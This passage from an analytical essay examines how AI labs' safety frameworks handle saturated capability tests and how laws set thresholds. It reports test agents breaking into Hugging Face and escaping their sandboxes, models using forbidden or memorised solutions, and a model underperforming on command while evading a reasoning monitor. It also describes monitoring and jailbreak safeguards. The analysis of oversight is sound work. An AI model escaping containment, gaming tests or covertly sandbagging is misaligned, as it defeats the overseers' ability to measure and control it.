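In its place came a threshold for automating AI research, which a model could reach in two ways. It could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or it could cause "dramatic acceleration", meaning two years of progress in one at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. It estimated that computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms had added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after initial training a factor of 3:

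4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two such years in one would be 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold.

Version 2.1 split these into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 for the entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for the acceleration. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 security and make a written case that it had acceptably reduced the risks of a model pursuing its own goals.

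### The tests run out

By late 2025, the tests for ruling out AI R&D-4 were failing. Anthropic warned in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report published with the model, that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". The model's test results were approaching or passing the levels Anthropic had set for ruling them out. Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that exceeded Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgement of ability.

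Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, reported that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research and that Anthropic expected to stop using them. In one, the model had to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. Anthropic had set the threshold at a 300-fold speedup, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental harness, more than double its result with the standard one, which had evidently understated the model's ability. The model also used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, though Anthropic did not think such problems changed the overall picture.

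The biology results show the same loss, with one exception.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Level for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the acquisition of a virus, first task | 0.845 | 0.79 | below 0.5 rules out the need for ASL-3 |
| Planning the acquisition of a virus, second task | 0.912 | 0.90 | below 0.5 rules out the need for ASL-3 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 47.7% | 48.3% | expert virologists: 22.1% |
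| Creative biology questions | 52.4% | 60.3% | biology PhDs: 14% |
| Critical failures in experts' protocols, out of 18 | 5.6 | 6.6 | below 1.8 would prevent ruling out ASL-4 |

The critical failures come from a trial in which PhD-level experts used the model to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols still contained several errors that would have ruined the work, so the trial gave some upper limit on how much the model could help. The two models are harder to compare because the experts using Opus 4.5 had four days and those using Opus 4.6 had three.

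Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, solving nearly all of Cybench's challenges when allowed 30 tries at each. No safeguard depended on these results, because the policy had no formal threshold for cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic still said it would invest more in harder tests and in monitoring for misuse.

### The survey of 16 staff

With the automated tests for AI research saturated, Anthropic based its decision about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better harnesses and tools. According to the system card, none believed it could. They thought the model had enough "raw power" but could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and was poor at finding simple solutions and revising its conclusions. Their estimates of how much it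 had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

The count of zero is less certain than it looks because it depends on how Anthropic interpreted five answers. The same card lists 11 people who thought replacement unlikely, three who thought it likely and two who thought it already possible. Taken at face value, the last five answers put Opus 4.6 at or near the threshold. Anthropic had also not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold, though it expected a model over it to get many across most kinds of work.

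Even a unanimous answer from 16 people would be weak evidence about the whole staff. If 17% of the staff thought replacement likely, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. This sample also wasn't random, because Anthropic deliberately included people in general research and infrastructure, whereas earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. Including them gives a better picture of the range of jobs, but they may know less about what the model can do.

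A survey can't saturate in the way that the tests it replaced can, and staff can describe weaknesses that no one had thought to test for. But they work for the company whose product they are judging, and outsiders can't repeat the survey.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* confirms that Anthropic's judgement of the risk also rested mainly on these 16 people. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought that the system for deciding had broken down and that every other company's was worse.

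Anthropic acknowledged that the case for ruling out AI R&D-4 was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought near-future models would very likely be able to cross the threshold. On 10 February it published the promised sabotage report, explaining that ruling the threshold out now required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security, so with the report Anthropic had taken both steps that AI R&D-4 required, without declaring that the model had reached the threshold.

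### Version 3.0 and the doubling of progress

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that preset capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected, and described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

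In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet describe in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It therefore recommended that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but did not promise to meet that standard regardless of what others did. It did promise a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments.

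The new policy had only one threshold for AI research, the compression of two years of progress into one. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that Anthropic had previously defined AI R&D-5 this way. Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, which Opus 4.6 had approached, along with the promise of a written case that it had made the risks acceptable.

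Readers then asked what it meant to double the rate of progress. In version 3.1 Anthropic clarified that AI capabilities as a whole must improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Version 3.4 gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

two normal years in one: 9 × 9 = 81

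Because each year's gains multiply the last year's, doubling the rate squares the yearly factor. Nine-fold progress becomes 81-fold, not 18-fold.

The example also shows that AI could double the pace of algorithmic research without bringing Anthropic to its threshold. Algorithms would then improve 9-fold in a year while computing power still grew 3-fold. Total progress would be 27-fold, which is only a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, or three years' worth in one.

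Version 3.4 also covered the case where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms improved 9-fold, total progress would still be 9-fold. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, even though progress would be much slower without the AI. It argued that the trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold was meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. It admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

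A model can now cross the threshold in either of two ways. It can fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or Anthropic can observe or expect a doubling that AI has plausibly caused. The doubling must be measured against both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Replacing the entire research staff is a much higher bar than replacing one junior researcher.

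### The slope of a capability index

A definition based on the rate of progress needs a different kind of measurement, because a single score cannot show acceleration. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it used a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one scale and looked at how steeply its models' scores were rising. If the recent slope is at least twice the earlier one, the rate of progress may have doubled.

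Whether the same scores fall above or below the threshold can depend on when the recent period begins. Suppose an index rises steadily by 10 points a year, from 135 in July 2025 to 140 in January 2026, and a new model then scores 146 in April. Measured from January, the index has gained 6 points in three months, or 24 a year, which is 2.4 times the earlier rate. Measured from July, it has gained 11 points in nine months, or about 15 a year, which is 1.5 times the earlier rate. Saturation makes the result even less reliable, because the newest point on the curve depends on the few benchmarks that the newest model hasn't saturated.

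Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Mythos Preview that the model's gains were above the previous trend, but concluded that they were "specifically attributable to factors other than AI-accelerated R&D". It reported that early claims that the model had produced large research gains had not held up. But it ruled out the threshold mainly because, in extensive use by staff, the model did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

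Anthropic considered acceleration because of the slope, but relied on staff judgement to settle the question, as it had for Opus 4.6. This is a reasonable use of an index, since a curve can't show what caused it to bend. But it means Anthropic need not act on a steeper slope if it attributes the change to human researchers or more computing power.

Anthropic can rely on an earlier assessment when it evaluates a later model. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR agreed in October, but mainly because it thought the models' abilities were still limited.

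### Honesty about judgement or a moving threshold

A critic could read this history as a company raising each bar when its models got near it. Self-replication stopped triggering stronger protections in 2024. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard covers. It once treated fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the virology trial as an important warning, but had lowered that figure to 1.8 by Opus 4.6. It dropped the entry-level researcher threshold less than three weeks after predicting that models would soon be able to cross it.

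Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's own argument that the old policy created a perverse incentive. Crossing a threshold could require very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. Saturation makes it easier for such an incentive to affect the decision. When a model clearly fails a good test, the result settles the question whatever the company would prefer, but a survey or a written argument involves many small choices that wishful thinking can influence.

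On the more charitable reading, saturation forced Anthropic to admit how much it had always relied on judgement. The tasks in its first policy were placeholders and the 50% pass mark was a cautious guess, although the policy looked objective. The Opus 4.6 card is much less tidy, but it includes the 427-fold speedup and the five awkward survey answers, which an outsider could not have discovered. Anthropic also took the precautions that crossing AI R&D-4 would have required.

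Some of the individual changes also look better on closer inspection. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, so the model would have been on the safe side of either virology figure. Anthropic excluded insiders because it thought the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, which doesn't require theft. The May 2026 revision of the threshold for novel weapons made one condition easier to meet and another harder. The weapons now need only the potential to match COVID-19's consequences, whereas the earlier wording required far greater damage. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, when previously it only had to help a team significantly.

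Saturation is a good reason to change the evidence, but it doesn't explain raising the AI-research threshold. Under the old rule, if Anthropic could no longer show that a model was less capable than an entry-level researcher, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have had other good reasons to focus on runaway acceleration, since automating one junior job is a long way from that. But the change removed the old threshold just as it was about to matter. The risk reports preserve much of the old written case, because Anthropic still promises to describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk, but it no longer promises that the risk will be acceptable.

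### Competition and the promise to pause

Anthropic gave a different reason for dropping its promise to pause. In 2023 it had committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. By 2026 it argued that overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

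This argument would apply equally if Anthropic had a perfect test proving that its newest model was dangerous, so it doesn't depend on saturated benchmarks. It also reverses part of the first policy, in which Anthropic wrote that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make such risks acceptable in its own. That promise was already conditional in Version 2.0, which had a footnote allowing weaker protections if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer.

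Saturation did make the old promise harder to keep. A company with saturated tests had to act as though a threshold had been crossed, so it might have to pause over a harmless model. Ambiguous results also made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic listed this among its reasons for the rewrite, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. Better tests would have helped with the ambiguity, but not with the political climate or the safeguards.

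Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model but can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The second is when all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the AI-research threshold, so each change to how that threshold is defined also changes when Anthropic would have to delay.

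Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive, because they thought it better for Anthropic to admit constraints than to retain promises it would not keep. They had already doubted that the company would pause, but they still regretted losing the promise to do so, since an actual pause would have been a credible signal that it took the risks seriously.

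Anthropic then slowed down, though it had not promised to. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and version 3.4 does not tie such a delay to a test score. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The decision is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a disadvantage for safety while its competitors carry on, but the company chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time.

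## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

Three months before Anthropic's delay, OpenAI had slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because its tests could no longer show that the model was below the highest danger level, a situation its framework did cover. Google DeepMind prepares for similar doubt by setting alert thresholds some way below the abilities it considers dangerous.

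### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories of dangerous ability. The first version, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion and had four risk levels. The second, from April 2025, dropped persuasion and kept only the top two levels, High and Critical.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people |
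| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

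A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, because a model that can break into hardened systems could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The 2025 version added that OpenAI would halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI gives many of its tests an "indicative threshold", often the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI's leadership decides a model's level after an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, so passing a threshold does not determine the level by itself.

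In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out. The company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put three new models at High in both cybersecurity and biology, and below High in self-improvement.

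OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has since retired two of the tests behind the High cyber level, a set of hacking challenges and CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them. OpenAI was already treating its leading models as High, so no safeguard lapsed. Saturation does little harm when a company has already put the protections in place, as long as it has a harder test ready for the next level.

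### The break-in and the month that followed

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI then pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes its new monitoring and promises to revise its framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run it had held back |
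| 1 September | OpenAI declares that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra to a limited set of organisations |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. That underestimate is a good argument for acting on a danger that tests haven't ruled out.

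Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI became concerned about the model after several days of internal tests and expert assessments in early August. It announced its conclusion the day after reaching it, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted model weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

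In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of what its own AI could do, and noted that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. The two-week training pause was a response to the break-in rather than to any test score, but the August restrictions on Astra did follow from tests. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites both the break-in and the test results as reasons for slowing down.

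Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development is debatable. Read strictly, the promise required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra until it had specified the safeguards for a Critical model. Instead, OpenAI introduced new controls and continued the work that met them. It could reply that these controls were the missing specification, and that in August it had not yet found Astra to be Critical. The clause doesn't cover cases where the company merely can't rule out the Critical level, although companies will usually face that situation first.

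### A perfect score and a better test

ExploitBench was the most clearly saturated test. It measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. The model gets five tries at each flaw. It earns full credit if any try runs the attacker's own code, and otherwise gets partial credit for the steps it completed. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

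Five tries make a perfect score easier to reach than it sounds. If a model succeeds on half its tries, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success on a given flaw is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Such a model would fully exploit about 40 of the 41 flaws, so a score near 100% can't distinguish it from one that never fails.

OpenAI also suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead attacked the browser engine using a different flaw it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded on 31.5% of attempts, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September. The drop from 100% is not a reliable measure of contamination, because success was defined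 differently in the two tests and the newer flaws may be harder. But the new test could again distinguish between models. During it, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI reports several other cyber results. The ExploitGym figure for Astra comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym: exploiting 869 known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% |
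| SEC-bench Pro: finding 183 flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench: analysing 262 programs without source code, four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking out through 22 pieces of software | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

SRE-Bench was new to OpenAI's system cards, and scores on it are already close to the maximum when a model gets four tries. If a company replaces its tests only when it writes a new card, some of the replacements may already be saturated by the time it publishes the card.

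No benchmark score could show that Astra met the definition of Critical, which concerns unknown flaws in real, well-defended systems. OpenAI therefore had Astra attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research, and Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account in no more than 12 hours.

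These experiments are much stronger evidence than ExploitBench, but they fall a little short of the definition. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described two. Irregular, the security company that ran FrontierCyber, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for the lower level, but it cautiously chose the higher one. That choice was easier to make because OpenAI had already spent August building safeguards for a Critical model.

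Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 seems to have played no part. The system card's assessment of dangerous abilities does not mention the benchmark, and neither do OpenAI's three earlier posts on Astra's cyber abilities, although the launch post lists it alongside ExploitBench as a benchmark that Astra saturates. OpenAI had also slowed its work on Astra almost four weeks before ARC Prize published the score.

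### What the safeguards do and cost

Security professionals outside the small group of launch testers can apply for Daybreak Blue, a version of Astra with looser restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, while Daybreak Blue completed 92%. Much of the protection therefore depends on how well OpenAI vets applicants.

OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies searched for serious jailbreaks before release and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found some, which it says it has addressed. One part of those automated searches took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.

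Monitoring is probably the most expensive safeguard. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. In training and internal use, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert, and staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI thus applies the same rule to single events as to whole models, acting as if a danger is real when it can't rule it out.

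OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors. Constantin overstated this by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If monitored inference took half of the company's computing power, monitoring would use about a tenth of the total, which is still a large amount for a company to devote to watching its own models.

The external version of the monitoring has gaps. OpenAI doesn't apply it to an older programming interface, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time, and can't automatically pause some requests made through a newer one. OpenAI also acknowledges that a harmful action may happen before the monitor intervenes.

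### Biology: retiring tests at both ends

The biology results show how OpenAI treats saturated tests when a model is already at the High level. The adjusted scores count every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper estimate of what Astra knows.

| Test | Score | Adjusted score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
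| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI kept it at High. On the test of hands-on knowledge, the result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Of the 60 questions, Astra answered 38 correctly and declined or only partly answered 16. OpenAI thinks the last two tests in the table may be saturated and is considering retiring them. It would lose little by retiring them, because it already has the High safeguards in place and nobody is proposing to remove those safeguards.

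The tests for the Critical level matter more now, and Astra failed all four. It came closest to passing a test of predicting which variants of a harmless virus will assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls three of the thresholds difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

OpenAI retired two other Critical tests even though Astra had scored far below their thresholds, with 0% against a threshold of 30% on the first and 11% against 90% on the second. In the first test, the model had to pick out the one protein among five candidates that binds to a target. Some versions of the model had worked out from the name of a setting in the test environment that there was only one right answer. The second test compared the model's designs with another program's predictions, so it could reward a model for copying that program's mistakes.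 OpenAI deserves some credit for dropping both tests, since it could have kept them and treated the low scores as reassurance.

The case for keeping Astra below Critical in biology still depends on the model's failures, and a model can fail deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. These experiments show that Astra can underperform when told to, not that it did so on the biology tests, but they weaken any verdict that relies on low scores. The Critical verdict in cybersecurity doesn't have this problem because it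 rests on a working attack on a browser, which a model can't fake.

### Self-improvement: below High, then High

In September OpenAI judged that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement. It had already changed its tests because models were saturating Monorepo-Bench, a set of coding tasks from inside the company, and another test contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

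In the five remaining tests, Astra had to find bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, write fast code for the company's own chips, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model within five hours on a single GPU, and compete in machine-learning contests. OpenAI says its revised version of the contest test is closer to saturation than the original but more informative.

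The clearest evidence for the verdict came from OpenAI's collection of 41 bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra solved 32 of them (78%). OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High but doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't tell how far below it Astra fell. OpenAI mostly reports the other results as improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol. It also notes that tuning a small training run does not show that a model could design a full-scale one.

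OpenAI's verdict on self-improvement changed within 11 weeks. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model OpenAI is "deploying externally" at High, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below High. The card also separates the tests OpenAI used to assess High self-improvement from "additional informational assessments", which is useful because readers can see which results count.

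The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting this, but in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) he did not expect the extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough if they were ever needed. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, which makes low scores harder to trust. OpenAI's decision still compares well with Anthropic's in February. Both companies had a threshold based on how well a model could stand in for research staff, and OpenAI declared that its model had crossed it, while Anthropic removed the threshold from its framework.

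### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Below each level, the company sets an alert threshold for its tests.

The gap between the two has to allow for how much a model may improve before the company can respond:

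alert threshold ≤ critical level − monthly improvement × (months between tests + months to prepare safeguards)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some scale and models improve by 5 points a month. If the company tests every three months and needs two months to prepare, the alert should go off at 35 points or lower. Under the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to retest models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. OpenAI's experience suggests that even three months may be too long. The system cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out eight weeks apart, and the number of targets solved on Sandbox Bench rose from one to ten.

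Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for Google DeepMind's first cyber level in spring 2025. The company concluded that the model had not reached the level itself, but that a later model might in the foreseeable future. It responded by testing cyber abilities more often and speeding up its work on protections. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind said it needed more tests to tell whether the model had reached the critical level, and added protections in the meantime.

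By November 2025, Google DeepMind's older cyber test was nearly saturated. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the test's 12 hard challenges, but none of the 13 in a newer, harder set from start to finish, and the company judged that the model was still below the critical level. The newer set let the company put an upper limit on the model's ability again, but 13 failures are only modest evidence for that limit. A model with a 20% chance of solving each challenge would fail all 13 about 5% of the time.

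The critical level had changed in the meantime. In February 2025 it described a model that could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Under the September version, a model reaches the level if it helps enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This is closer to what people fear, but harder to test with a set of hacking challenges. The same revision added a level for harmful manipulation.

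### More safeguards, more tests or a new threshold

When its cyber tests could no longer rule out danger, OpenAI put safeguards in place first and improved its evidence afterwards. Google DeepMind treats its alert mainly as a reason to test more and prepare protections, and it has more time to find out whether it needs them. This approach wastes less effort if the model turns out to be harmless, but it requires a harder test to be ready and models to improve slowly enough for the warning to be useful. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first expressing doubt publicly, so more frequent testing alone would not have been enough.

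OpenAI was cautious about Astra's level, but it decided for itself, without an independent check, that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough. It published only a summary of the report behind that decision. A saturated test made OpenAI more willing to call the model dangerous, but whether it could sell the model then depended on its own judgement of the safeguards.

OpenAI may still change its thresholds. Constantin reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. In its own post, OpenAI said only that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release and to better reflect what future models can do. In November the company assessed GPT-6.2 with the same three categories and two levels. Rules for training would fill a gap, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test and not in a product. Raising the threshold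 for Critical would be harder to justify now that two models that OpenAI sells, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are above the current one.

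## Laws that depend on tests, computing power or a company's own framework

OpenAI decided for itself that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra were good enough, but laws in Europe and the United States now limit companies' freedom to make such decisions. Legislators must define which models a law covers and what the developers of those models must do. They can set a threshold of computing power, refer to tests of ability, or require each company to follow its own safety framework, and most laws combine these. A computing power threshold stays easy to check but becomes a worse guide to ability every year. Tests measure ability more directly, but someone has to keep replacing them. A duty to follow a framework stays current if the company revises the framework, but the company can also revise it in its own interest.

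### Computing power drifts away from ability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. In the European Commission's online edition, *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher.

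A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and a model can't lower it by deliberately underperforming. The trouble is that better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Anthropic's example of a normal year has algorithms becoming three times as efficient. At that rate, if a certain level of ability takes C operations today, then

operations needed after t years = C / 3ᵗ

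A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, which is California's threshold, could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and about five weeks later with fewer than 10²⁵, which is Europe's threshold. That later model would be just as dangerous but would fall below both thresholds.

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models as computing gets cheaper and ordinary developers start to exceed it. The experts who led drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models expected them to apply to only five to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures of models' ability, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

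California's higher threshold is more likely to miss capable models. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California counts operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in initial training. If Anthropic's count does too, most of those models are not "frontier models" under the state's law, although some were among the most capable in the world.

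Outsiders can't easily check the number either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament objected that the most demanding EU duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify both computing use and test results.

### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

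In EU law, computing power creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has such capabilities according to suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data and computing power and, in the Future of Life Institute's text of the annex, benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities. Under its guidance on AI agents, the Commission may also treat a model's autonomy or use of tools as decisive.

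One of the annex's criteria is how well a model adapts to new, distinct tasks. The annex doesn't name a benchmark or set a score, but ARC-AGI-3 was built to measure something close to this, so a high score on it could support a designation. The designation would matter most for a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, since models trained with more are already covered.

Saturation does less harm when a law uses a benchmark to classify models than it does in a safety framework, because a regulator deciding whether a model is among the most capable needs only a lower limit on its ability, which a near-perfect score still provides. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, says benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. A saturated test could meet that standard until ordinary models also reached near-perfect scores or developers trained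 narrowly for it.

The Commission must amend the computing threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the technology. It does so through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament and the member states' governments can block. They normally have three months to object, which is more than half the time ARC-AGI-3 lasted. If the Commission wrote a particular score into law, the leading models might pass it before the rule took effect. The Commission can also update the criteria in Annex XIII, according to Hannes Snellman's edition of Article 52.

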